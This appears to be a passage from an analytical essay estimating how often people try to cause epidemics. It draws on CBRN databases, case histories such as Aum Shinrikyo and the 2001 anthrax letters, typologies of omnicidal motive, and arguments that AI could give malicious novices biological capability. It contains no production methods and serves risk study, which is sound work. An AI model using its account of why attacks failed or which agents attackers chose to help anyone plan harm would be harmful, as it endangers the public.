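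Experts agree that attacks are rare but disagree about why. In *Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use* (2004), a study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to method. Analysts who worked from history thought terrorists posed little biological threat, while those who worked from the state of technology thought the threat was serious and growing. Frerichs and colleagues combined the two methods and found that terrorists and criminals had generally been more willing than states to use biological agents, but had struggled with one or more technical steps. They judged the chance of a very damaging attack to be low but rising, because technology kept lowering the barriers.

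### What the databases count

The fullest public record is a database of CBRN events involving groups and individuals outside government, searchable online through START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*. Righetti took the following figures from it and describes the events as attempts to obtain a weapon and the successes as cases where the attacker obtained one.

| Events | Number | Successes | Share |
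|---|---|---|---|
| All CBRN | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| CBRN, individuals only | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological, individuals only | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Many of these events would not count as attempts under a stricter definition. According to War on the Rocks, the lowest category in an earlier version of the data included groups that had only discussed seeking a CBRN weapon. Discussion alone falls far short of Righetti's one-month threshold.

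The events Righetti counts as successes probably differ from his description of them. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), START's own summary of the database, reports 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 events involved a biological agent, and 28 of those were attacks or attempted attacks. These shares, 48% and 21%, are so close to Righetti's 45% and 20% that he probably counted attempted attacks too. If so, his successes include people whose attacks failed and exclude people who obtained an agent but never used it. This matters because he uses the 20% as evidence of how often attackers overcome practical obstacles.

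Elsewhere in his report, Righetti says that the database contains 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. This figure is lower than the 130 because it leaves out all groups and everyone who wanted ricin or another toxin. According to his appendix, the attacker was an individual in 48 of the biological events, and the agent was something other than a toxin in 13 of those 48.

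Righetti estimates a misuse rate from the 13 cases. He counts six or seven of them, because at least half of the people whose education is known had been to university. He compares these with about 21 million people who have a science or engineering degree and enough money for the equipment. Over 30 years, that comes to one case per 100 million person-years, slightly below the American rate of public mass shootings. Some of the 13 would never have wanted an epidemic, but other people may have tried undetected. Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out, though nobody has the data to check.

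In an older and much smaller count, which Righetti cites, the researcher Seth Carus found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists who were interested in biological weapons. Eight of them acquired an agent, a success rate of 57%, but with so few cases that rate could easily be wrong. If Carus missed 26 cases in which terrorists failed to get one, the true rate was 20%.

Binder reports that CBRN events in the database increased rapidly in the early 1990s and have generally fallen since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017, and since 2011 no one has used, or tried to use, any biological agent except a toxin in an attack. Laboratory biology became cheaper and easier over the same period, so Frerichs and colleagues would have expected events to increase. But most of the events involved chemicals, and biology may still have been too hard for the people who wanted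 to misuse it.

### Four cases

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon salmonella food poisoning. They hoped to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote, and the outbreak was apparently a rehearsal. Nobody died. The cult still failed to take control of the county, and a deadlier agent would not obviously have helped.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later made sarin, had far more destructive aims. Righetti describes its biologist, Seiichi Endo, as trying to bring about an apocalyptic event. He cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. It tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax between 1990 and 1993, but Leitenberg says it never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Righetti also cites research by Richard Danzig and colleagues suggesting that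 poor laboratory conditions may have contributed to the failure. Even if the cult had succeeded, neither agent would have spread from person to person.

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Leitenberg thinks the sender was almost certainly a fully trained American scientist with access to dangerous strains and excellent working conditions. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. He had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute for 27 years, 20 of them on anthrax. Ivins had killed himself the previous month, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Some of his former colleagues doubt that he was responsible.

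Righetti mentions a suspicion that Ivins wanted to win political support for his anthrax vaccine research. If that is right, he needed to frighten people, and a few letters were enough. The text of the letters is better evidence of the sender's aims, because it holds whether or not Ivins sent them. Some letters named anthrax and others told the reader to take penicillin. Someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would have had good reason to leave out both.

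Al-Qaeda began working on anthrax in Afghanistan in 1997. Leitenberg calls the work extremely incompetent and says the group had barely begun preparations when allied troops seized its facilities in December 2001. Al-Qaeda too failed to obtain a harmful strain. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, wrote in a message of April 1999 that it had become aware of biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. Leitenberg concludes that exaggerated American warnings provoked the programme, and that similar warnings could help cause a future attack.

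The Islamic State had more money and territory than most terrorist groups. Its attacks, which were overwhelmingly chemical, account for most of a peak in the CBRN database between 2014 and 2017. Righetti cites research showing that both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda directed their scientists to weapons that aren't contagious, such as chemicals and anthrax, rather than contagious diseases such as Ebola. He suggests the groups may have avoided contagious agents because they could kill people on their own side.

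### Failure, switching and limited aims

Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to make biological weapons and failed. Aum then switched to sarin, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. The Islamic State mostly used chemical weapons, which were easier. The Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters did use biological agents, but nothing suggests that either wanted an epidemic.

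Many others have switched to easier weapons. Binder lists 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. A British couple, for example, planned a ricin attack in 2016 and then tried to make a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State gave up a chemical plot, failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and returned to chemicals before the police caught its members. Binder adds that many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered a CBRN weapon without anyone finding out.

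The public record contains hardly any failed attempts to cause an epidemic. One was by RISE, a small group in Chicago in the 1970s that wanted to kill most of humanity. Rose Hadshar, who compiled case histories for Righetti's report, examined organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons since 1970 and asked which would have tried to cause a pandemic if biology had been easier. She considered Aum a strong candidate and six others possible, including al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and RISE. Allowing for her doubts, she estimated that about 2.5 groups would have tried in those 54 years.

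This is an estimate of what people might have done in different circumstances, so it could be badly wrong. It is also based on organisations, whereas Righetti is mainly interested in lone actors. But if it is roughly right, most of those who pursued CBRN weapons did not want to cause a pandemic, and a few might have tried if they had thought they could.

### Is it too hard, or do too few people want it?

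The argument from difficulty relies heavily on the need for tacit knowledge. Righetti cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and a 2014 paper by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson for the view that written instructions don't replace practice. Even supervised students can need months to get an unfamiliar procedure to work, and a small group working in secret has nobody to ask for help.

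Frerichs and colleagues report that technical problems hampered even well-funded state programmes. Iraq spent an estimated $80 million on biological weapons and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A terrorist group might avoid some of these problems if a government gave it a finished weapon or trained its members, but Leitenberg found no evidence that any state had ever done so.

Critics reply that many of the examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that equipment, teaching materials and methods have improved since. State programmes also aimed to produce large quantities of dependable weapons for armies, a harder goal than a terrorist would necessarily have. Revill and Jefferson themselves say it is contested how easy such work is. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even people with doctorates would struggle with a pathogen outside their specialty, while others thought most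 novices could succeed. In another study he cites, twelve independent experts gave novices a 0 to 5% chance of success and highly skilled people a 55 to 75% chance.

The rival argument is that the difficulty of making a biological weapon hardly matters if almost nobody wants one. The practitioners Olvera interviewed think that people who want to do harm weigh the benefits of a method against its drawbacks. For almost any practical goal, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable than a biological weapon. Olvera believes writers on AI risk have neglected this, because they ask how AI could help someone make a biological weapon and give less thought to why anyone would choose one.

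Leitenberg also thinks the threat has been exaggerated, but he bases this more on terrorists' incompetence than on their lack of motive. He argues that international terrorist groups know little or no microbiology, and that no known group had mastered even the basics. This is a good reason to expect their attempts to fail, but it does not show how many groups would try if the work were easier. His account of al-Qaeda suggests that at least one group became interested because it thought the work was easy.

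Toxins provide a partial test of whether difficulty alone explains the rarity of bioterrorism. Leitenberg says that ricin is far simpler to produce than a living agent, so if difficulty were the only reason, plots with toxins should be common. But toxins account for only about half of the biological events in Binder's summary, or around two a year worldwide. Something else must discourage people from using them, which fits well with the practitioners' explanation that simpler weapons usually serve an attacker better. The test is much less informative about epidemics, because someone who wanted to kill millions of people would have no use for ricin.

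Governments may also have prevented attacks. According to Leitenberg, the United States appropriated $64 billion for defence against biological weapons in the years after the anthrax letters. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, doubts that sound policy explains the lack of attacks. He suggests that the campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted terrorists' plans, or that terrorists were never very interested or capable. Binder finds that the number of plots abandoned or stopped by the authorities seems to follow changes in enforcement, so policing probably had some effect, at least on CBRN plots in general.

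Mauroni wrote just after a well-known forecast had failed. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress said terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. Nobody did, by Mauroni's definition. One failed forecast is weak evidence, since an event with a 60% chance of happening should fail to happen four times in ten. But it does show that officials' level of concern is a poor measure of how many people are working on a weapon.

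### How difficulty hides motive

A low number of attempts can't settle the argument, because difficulty reduces attempts as well as successes. Most people won't spend a year on something they expect to fail. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic may read a little about what it would take and decide that it is hopeless. That person never makes an attempt and usually leaves no trace.

Suppose there is one recorded attempt per decade to cause an epidemic. The table gives two hypothetical explanations for this rate and shows what would happen under each if a new tool led nine in ten of the people who want to cause an epidemic to start working on one.

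| | People who want an epidemic, per decade | Share who start now | Attempts per decade now | Attempts per decade with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few want it | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1.8 |
| Many want it but expect to fail | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 900 |

The record is the same in both cases, but the tool adds less than one attempt per decade in the first and 899 in the second. More years of similar data would improve the estimate of the attempt rate, but they still couldn't show how many people had wanted to try.

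Al-Qaeda provides some direct evidence that a motive for bioterrorism can stay hidden until the weapons seem feasible. Its leaders already wanted to kill large numbers of Americans, and they began to pursue biological weapons because they heard that these might be easy to make.

The number of people with a hidden motive must be limited, though, because those who want mass death but think biology is too hard can still use a car or a gun. Vehicle attacks on the public in economically advanced countries since 2013, and public mass shootings in the United States before 2019, together averaged about 160 per decade. If a thousand people per decade wanted to cause an epidemic, and even a third of them switched to an easier method, as the plotters did in at least 12 of the 32 abandoned CBRN plots, there would be more of these attacks than actually happen.

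This makes the second row of the table look too high, but it doesn't show that the first is right. Most people who want an epidemic might see no point in killing ten strangers with a truck, in which case few would switch. The abandoned plots are a poor guide to this group, because most involved people who would have been satisfied with an ordinary terrorist attack. A hundred people per decade who want an epidemic would also be hard to detect in the figures for other kinds of violence. A tool that led most of them to start could still increase attempts almost a hundredfold.

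### Attempts nobody hears about

The public record also misses some people who did start pursuing an attack. It shows 0.3 ricin incidents a year in the United States, but some of Righetti's experts suspect there are ten or more. Part of the gap exists because START's main database leaves out purely criminal cases, including four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012.

START has begun a separate database for such crimes, which it describes as a prototype. It contains 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. Binder's percentages imply that about 29 of these involved a biological agent, always a toxin, and that about 20 involved ricin. If the US share of the ricin cases matched its share of the whole database, there were about 12 American cases in roughly ten years. That is more than one a year, or three to four times Righetti's public figure. The rest of the gap could be cases that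 police kept quiet, or the experts' estimate could be too high.

If the database missed 29 out of every 30 lone pursuits of living agents, the true number would be about 400 rather than Righetti's 13. The rate would then be about 0.3 per million person-years, similar to the rate of attempted murder-suicide among airline pilots. But living agents may not be as badly undercounted as ricin. Local police can deal with a man who makes a little ricin to poison his wife, whereas someone caught with a dangerous virus would probably attract national attention. The authorities would also have a stronger reason to keep such a case secret, though.

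Governments also affect which events enter the database. China reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others from 1990 to 2024. The United States accounts for a fifth of all events and over a third of the identified people in START's database of attackers, which Binder attributes largely to the country's open courts. START uses only public sources and does not interview investigators, so it would miss a plot that an intelligence service stopped and never disclosed.

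Some attacks can also pass for natural outbreaks. Health officials in Oregon first blamed the salmonella outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The attack came to light about a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Without that quarrel, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history might still be recorded as an accident. A failed release that made only a few people ill could easily go unnoticed.

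The record may also include attempts that never happened. According to Leitenberg, reports that al-Qaeda's offshoots in Britain, France and Iraq produced ricin were spurious. False alarms like these can remain in public discussion for years and make terrorists seem more interested and capable than they are. They probably don't outnumber the attempts missing from the record, since someone who works alone and gives up after a few weeks generates no reports.

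### Hoaxes and COVID-19

Hoaxes are much more common than attacks. Reviewing the five years to the end of 2013, Mauroni found a few abortive attempts to use ricin and "numerous anthrax hoaxes involving harmless white powders", though he gives no total. A hoaxer with only an envelope and some powder can close a building and get into the news. This fits Brian Jenkins's argument that terrorists can get most of the publicity of an unconventional weapon without making one.

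Hoaxes show that many people are willing to exploit the fear of biological weapons, but most hoaxers do not want to commit mass murder. Someone who wants to frighten an office or settle a grudge can do so with harmless powder. Using real anthrax would gain him little and put him at greater risk of killing himself. Most hoaxers would therefore have no reason to switch to real biological weapons if a tool made them easier to produce, and the number of hoaxes is a poor guide to how many people would attack if they could.

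COVID-19 showed how much damage an epidemic could do, but a 2022 RAND study by John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna found that it did not visibly raise interest in bioterrorism within the Islamic State or al-Qaeda. START's database, which covers events up to June 2024, shows no surge either. Every attack it records since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

The pandemic may have discouraged jihadist groups by showing that they couldn't keep a contagious disease away from their own supporters. The same evidence could have encouraged a group that wanted to kill people everywhere. There are few such groups, and their plans might take years to be discovered, so the lack of known plots by 2024 is only modestly reassuring. The RAND study covered jihadist organisations, whose caution may not extend to people acting alone.

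COVID-19 did little to show how much the difficulty of making biological weapons prevents bioterrorism, because the pandemic didn't give terrorists the laboratory skills they lacked. Terrorist groups' lack of new interest in these weapons is consistent with not wanting an epidemic, but also with wanting to cause one and believing they can't.

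## Who would want to start an epidemic?

Someone who starts an epidemic can't choose who dies, limit where it spreads, or stop it, so an epidemic is useless for most of the purposes that lead people to violence. It might suit a few small groups of people, and their size is hard to estimate because so few of them have ever acted.

### States and organised groups

States are the best equipped to make biological weapons, but Frerichs and colleagues found that they are generally less willing to use them than terrorists and criminals are. A contagious disease could spread to a state's own population and army, and other governments could retaliate if they traced the outbreak. Torres (2016) makes a similar argument about nuclear war in *Who would destroy the world?* North Korea's leaders may want to dominate the world, but an all-out nuclear exchange could make crops fail worldwide, and they would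 then struggle to control a large territory.

A state that wants to kill people abroad can usually do it with bombs or missiles, which it can aim and stop using. If it wants a biological weapon, a noncontagious agent such as anthrax puts its own side at less risk than a contagious one. A contagious agent has the advantage that the outbreak might pass as natural. But a secret attack can't force an enemy to accept a demand, so secrecy helps only a state that wants the deaths or disruption for their own sake.

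New technology could change these incentives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines weapons that would let whichever country struck first destroy its enemy and survive. An ordinary government might then attack just because it feared the other side would. The nearest equivalent for epidemics would be a vaccine that reliably protected only one side.

Most terrorist groups want to govern a place or change how others govern it, which requires the place and its people to survive. Torres points out that the Irish Republican Army couldn't have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. Using a weapon of total destruction would likewise have defeated the Islamic State's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East.

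### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a few people would want mass destruction even if it made no sense for almost everyone else. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies greatly strengthen preventive policing or global governance. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

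Most people care about things like money, status and comfort, but the hypothesis assumes that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual" and lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible reasons. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that some small fraction of people would choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating. If enough people have the means to destroy civilisation, some of them would choose to do it.

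He illustrates this with an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. Vehicle attacks make this believable. Jenkins and Butterworth's database lists about 21 a year, and if even half of those drivers had used a bomb instead, they would have destroyed about a hundred cities in a decade.

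Bostrom's biological example is harder to accept. He imagines that five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make an agent that kills billions after a single release. He thinks civilisation would then probably be destroyed within a few years, and notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons and would probably have used them. But a group that wants a terrible weapon doesn't necessarily want one that kills billions. Al-Qaeda directed its scientists towards agents that aren't contagious, so Aum is the better example. Rose Hadshar estimates that about 2.5 groups would have tried to cause a pandemic in 54 years, or one every 22 years. An easy method might attract more groups, but her figure gives little support for expecting a catastrophe within a few years.

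The argument from human variety also doesn't establish how large the residual is. If one person in a million belongs to it, a group of 10 million capable people would include about ten members. If the share is one in a billion, there is only about a 1% chance that the group includes even one. Both shares are consistent with Bostrom's claim that some such people exist. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

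### Torres's typology

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complains that researchers have studied dangerous technologies in detail but lumped their potential users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else to die and be willing to die too. States and political terrorists do not meet both conditions, and neither do most suicide bombers, who give up their own lives to help their group survive.

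Torres's lists of those who might pass include superintelligent machines and four kinds of people. Torres also suggests matching each kind with the weapons that would suit its aims. The last column of the table shows whether an epidemic would suit each one's aims.

| Type | Possible reason | Would an epidemic suit them? |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | The world must end before a better one can begin | Possibly, if they see disease as part of the promised end |
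| Radical environmentalists | Other species would recover if there were fewer people, or none | Partly, since it would reduce the population but probably not end it |
| Negative utilitarians | Without people there would be no human suffering | Poorly, since it would cause great suffering and leave survivors |
| People with idiosyncratic motives | Revenge, or a wish to kill as many people as possible before dying | Only if they hate people in general |

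Negative utilitarians believe that morality requires us to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend destroying humanity, which he treated as a problem for the theory. Torres expects a negative utilitarian who acted on the theory to prefer a weapon likely to kill everyone.

A realistic epidemic would fall far short of that. Righetti puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at 20 million over three years, or about one person in 400. He estimates that a deliberate epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, or about one in 3,200. Someone who wanted human extinction, or even Bostrom's 15%, would consider either a failure. They might still try, out of ignorance or in the hope of finding something much worse, but knowing more about epidemics would give them less reason to choose an ordinary one.

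Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous people by their aims instead of their motives. The four aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, provoke global violence or an apocalyptic war, and cause human extinction. Sorting by aim is more useful for thinking about epidemics, because some of the people most likely to want one would not destroy the world if they could.

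The clearest case of a group that wanted to kill most of humanity, but not everyone, is RISE in Chicago, whose members hoped to repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Ted Kaczynski, the former professor who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, also wanted civilisation to collapse without human extinction. Torres thinks eco-anarchists like him might choose engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons. Some apocalyptic believers also expect to be among the survivors.

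Anyone who wants a select group to survive has to protect it from the disease. This makes the project harder and gives even people who accept billions of deaths a reason to fear an epidemic they can't control. RISE shows that the motive can exist, but one small group in the 1970s is very little evidence of how common it is.

### People with a grievance

Torres thinks people with idiosyncratic motives are probably the most numerous type. One example is the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. They killed 13 people and had built 99 improvised explosive devices. If their larger propane bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died. Torres finds it plausible that both would have pressed a doomsday button. Another example is Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who, after a long zoning dispute, spent more than two hours destroying buildings in a Colorado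 town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004. He then shot himself, and nobody else died. Torres asks what would happen if someone like him held a grudge against civilisation instead of a town.

These cases show that one or two people will sometimes prepare a violent attack carefully, but they are much weaker evidence that such people would start an epidemic. Heemeyer had a quarrel with particular people, and some sympathetic residents said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone. An epidemic would mostly kill people who had never heard of the dispute. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine attackers, is a better example of someone who might want an epidemic, because he wrote about hating humans in general. But even he chose to attack his own school, where he could see the results. People with personal motives who have used chemical or biological agents have mostly attacked individuals, often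 by contaminating food.

A lone attacker's ideology may also be a poor guide to what he wants. *Disaggregating Lone actor Grievance fuelled Violence* (Clemmow, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes research suggesting that lone terrorists and mass murderers may be better understood as one group whose violence grows out of grievances. Righetti similarly suspects that some people decide on violence first and find an ideology to justify it afterwards. He cites a *New York Times* account that described the man who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 as someone intent on mass violence who happened to pick a political rally.

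If this is common, watching only for people with apocalyptic or misanthropic beliefs would miss many potential attackers. But the people it missed may not be likely to choose biology. Someone who mainly wants to commit violence, and doesn't much care what it achieves, can use a gun immediately instead of spending months in a laboratory.

### From belief to action

Righetti distinguishes between people who would say in a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take real steps to make a pathogen. Only the last group counts as having a motive here. Pressing a button takes no effort and leaves little time for second thoughts, so the number of people who would press it probably overstates how many are dangerous.

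In 2018 Torres published a study with 15 cases of people who had expressed or acted on a wish for mass death. Righetti quotes one misanthrope from the study who wrote, "I email the president weekly and beg him to push the button." This person wanted the world to end but asked somebody else to do it. Others said they would welcome a new virus that killed people, which also requires no work from them.

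Surveys can also overstate support for a rare view, because people who answer carelessly or as a joke can outnumber those who hold it. Suppose one person in 1,000 sincerely wants an epidemic, and 4% of respondents choose yes or no at random. In a survey of 10,000 people, about ten sincere respondents and 200 careless ones would say yes. Measured support would be 2.1%, about twenty times the true figure. For support for political murder in America, Righetti therefore uses an estimate of 2% from Westwood and colleagues (2022) that allows for inattentive respondents.

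Some people with extreme beliefs act on them. Righetti lists antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, among the ideologies that might motivate an epidemic attack. He says some such extremists have experimented with AI, and cites the 2025 bombing in Palm Springs, California. That attacker had access to AI but still used a bomb, which fits the general preference for familiar weapons. But one case is weak evidence of what other people would do, especially if AI became much better at helping with laboratory work.

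### Estimating attempts from beliefs

Righetti uses the same distinction between belief and action to estimate how many Americans try to cause an epidemic each year:

*attempts per year = people with relevant beliefs × share who support violence × share of those who act each year × share of actions aimed at an epidemic*

He starts with three kinds of belief: misanthropic, apocalyptic and radical environmentalist. No survey counts the people who hold them, so he compares the sizes of online communities. Reddit forums about misanthropy and antinatalism have 90,000 to 200,000 members, 5 to 12% as many as Reddit's main environmental forum. Polls suggest that 20 to 40 million Americans are mainstream environmentalists, so he infers that there are 1 to 4 million misanthropes. His estimates for the other two groups are much smaller.

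He nevertheless estimates a total of only 100,000 to 1 million people for all three, which is lower than his count of misanthropes. He may have discounted that count because, as he warns, online groups attract jokers, but he doesn't show the adjustment.

He estimates support for violence from polls in which 2 to 8% of people in other groups approved of political murder or suicide bombing. He multiplies these figures by up to four because he expects people with more extreme beliefs to be more willing to support violence.

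He then looks at how often supporters of violence act on their views. He estimates that about 185,000 American Muslims think suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, while about 29 Americans a year joined foreign jihadist groups, or roughly one in 6,300 supporters. On the far right, he compares about 450,000 supporters of political murder with 0.7 killings a year, or one killing a year for every 650,000 supporters. He rounds these to a range from one in 6,000 to one in 600,000.

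The table combines his assumptions. The middle column uses values that roughly reproduce his median result.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with relevant beliefs | 105,000 | 330,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Share who support violence | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Supporters who act each year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of actions aimed at an epidemic | 10% | 22% | 50% |
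| Attempts per year | 0.00035 | 0.1 | 28 |

The factors are very unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values at once, so Righetti ran a simulation that varied them separately. It gave a 90% interval of 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year. Among the 210 million Americans of working age, this is about 0.00003 to 0.008 attempts per million person-years, which he reports as 0.00002 to 0.01. The median is 0.0005 per million person-years, or one attempt nationwide every ten years. If people with science or engineering degrees are no more inclined to try than anyone else, they would make about one attempt a century.

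Righetti treats this range as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies, and ideology is only one reason for violence. It leaves out people with a private grudge, people who choose an ideology after deciding to attack, and people with self-interested motives like the one some attribute to Bruce Ivins. These omissions could help explain why the median is only a twentieth of the rate Righetti derives from recorded attempts to obtain biological agents.

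However, the estimate could still be too high if the factors it does include are too high. Righetti assumes that 10 to 50% of actions would be aimed at an epidemic, and calls this highly uncertain. In Jackson and Frelinger's sample of terrorist attacks, only two in 5,000 involved biological agents. If that share replaced the 22% in the middle column, the result would fall from one attempt every ten years to one in more than 5,000 years. This is probably too low, because most terrorists don't want mass death and the difficulty of biology deters some who do. But the estimate depends heavily on this share, and there is almost no evidence for what it should be.

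The assumed rate at which supporters act may also be too high. Jihadist groups have recruiters, propaganda and somewhere for recruits to go, whereas a misanthrope may have only an internet forum. Joining an organisation is also very different from working alone on a pathogen for a month.

Righetti makes another estimate from Torres's 15 cases, of which he considers only three close enough to be useful: Kaczynski, Harris and Aum's biologist, Seiichi Endo. He adds Ivins and judges that between 0.5 and 3 people with science or engineering degrees would try to cause an epidemic over 20 years. Among 21 million such people, that is 0.001 to 0.007 attempts per million person-years, which is in the upper part of the range he gets from beliefs. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates depend on his judgement of what people would do with a weapon they never had.

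## Do the people with the skill have the motive, and does AI change that?

Few people want to start an epidemic, and few are able to. If hardly anyone belongs to both groups, that would help explain why nobody is known to have done it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, observed that building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. He warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of many more people, because individuals would need only knowledge.

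In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this idea to AI and added a claim about character. He writes that anyone able to release a plague today is probably a biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to want to kill a huge number of people. A disturbed loner might want to, but he lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

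The argument combines a claim about numbers with a claim about motive. Very few people have the skill, and those few are less inclined to misuse it than everyone else. A short calculation shows how much each claim matters:

*growth in attempts = (skilled people + newcomers × newcomers' relative motive) ÷ skilled people*

Suppose that 10,000 specialists can carry out an attack and that AI gives the same ability to 990,000 other people.

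| Newcomers' inclination to try, compared with specialists | Attempts, compared with before |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 21 times as many |
| The same | 100 times as many |
| Five times | 496 times as many |

Attempts rise steeply in every row, even the one where specialists are the more dangerous group. So Amodei could be wrong about biologists' character and still be right to worry, because his conclusion depends mainly on how many people gain the ability. The newcomers' motives still make a large difference to the result.

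### Education and terrorism

Research on terrorists gives little support to the idea that educated people are too comfortable to become violent. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with Lebanese people of similar age. About 47% of the fighters had at least a secondary education, compared with 38% of the population, and the fighters were slightly less likely to be poor. In Palestinian opinion polls, better-educated people were no less likely to support attacks on Israelis.

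In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) identified the degree subjects of 178 members of violent Islamist groups. Engineers made up 44% of them, far more than their share of students. Gambetta and Hertog thought a taste for order and certainty, combined with frustrated ambition, was a more likely explanation than groups recruiting engineers to build bombs. Many of the engineers came from countries with too few good jobs for graduates. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers had better prospects, they were not over-represented.

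The Saudi exception supports part of Amodei's argument, since it suggests that a good career restrains people. But it also means that the restraint can disappear when a career goes badly. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, so their training contributed to violence only when combined with a particular ideology.

These studies cover members of organisations, which choose whom to accept. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) found that Palestinian groups sent older and better-educated bombers against more important targets, and that these bombers killed more people and were less likely to fail or get caught. A group therefore has good reason to prefer educated volunteers. Suppose graduates are no more eager to join than anyone else and make up one in ten volunteers. If a group accepts half of the graduates but only a tenth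 of the others, graduates will make up 36% of its members.

Lone actors aren't recruited, so their education should be a better guide to who is willing. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties who acts alone and has no particular expertise, which is close to Amodei's disturbed loner. But among the lone actors known to have pursued living biological agents whose education Righetti could establish, at least half had been to university. People without training may rule out biology before they start, which would explain the difference. If so, the high share of university-educated people reflects who thinks biology is feasible, and it could fall once AI makes biology look feasible to others.

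None of this research tests Amodei's claim directly. A fighter with a secondary education, or an engineer who can't find work, is in a very different position from an established virologist. The research refutes the general claim that education prevents terrorism, but it doesn't show whether the few people with the most dangerous skills are unusually unlikely to misuse them.

### When skill and motive meet

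Airline pilots are a better comparison for virologists. They too have long training, a respected career and a lot to lose, and doctors check their health regularly. Yet they attempt murder-suicide at a rate of about 0.33 per million person-years, roughly twelve times the rate of vehicle attacks among American adults. Unlike a pilot, a virologist would need to prepare, but pilots show that a stable career doesn't reduce the rate to zero.

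Amodei names Ted Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions. He says none of them used a contagious agent because even they lacked the ability. It is doubtful that this explains all three cases. Kaczynski was a mathematician who made bombs, and whoever sent the anthrax letters seems to have wanted to frighten people, not to start an epidemic. Only Aum clearly had both sufficiently destructive aims and a biological programme that failed.

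Expertise may also create motive. Righetti points out that people are more likely to begin work they expect to succeed at, and this applies most strongly to experts. If a virologist and a shop assistant feel the same hatred, the virologist is more likely to start work on an attack because he can see how to finish it. But experts also know how much can go wrong and how poorly an epidemic would serve most purposes. A novice who gets confident answers from a chatbot may underestimate both problems. AI could therefore increase the number of attempts by making success look likely, even where it does little to improve the actual odds.

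Some trained people do come under suspicion. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This use alone does not show that any of them wanted to cause mass death.

### How many Americans already have the skill?

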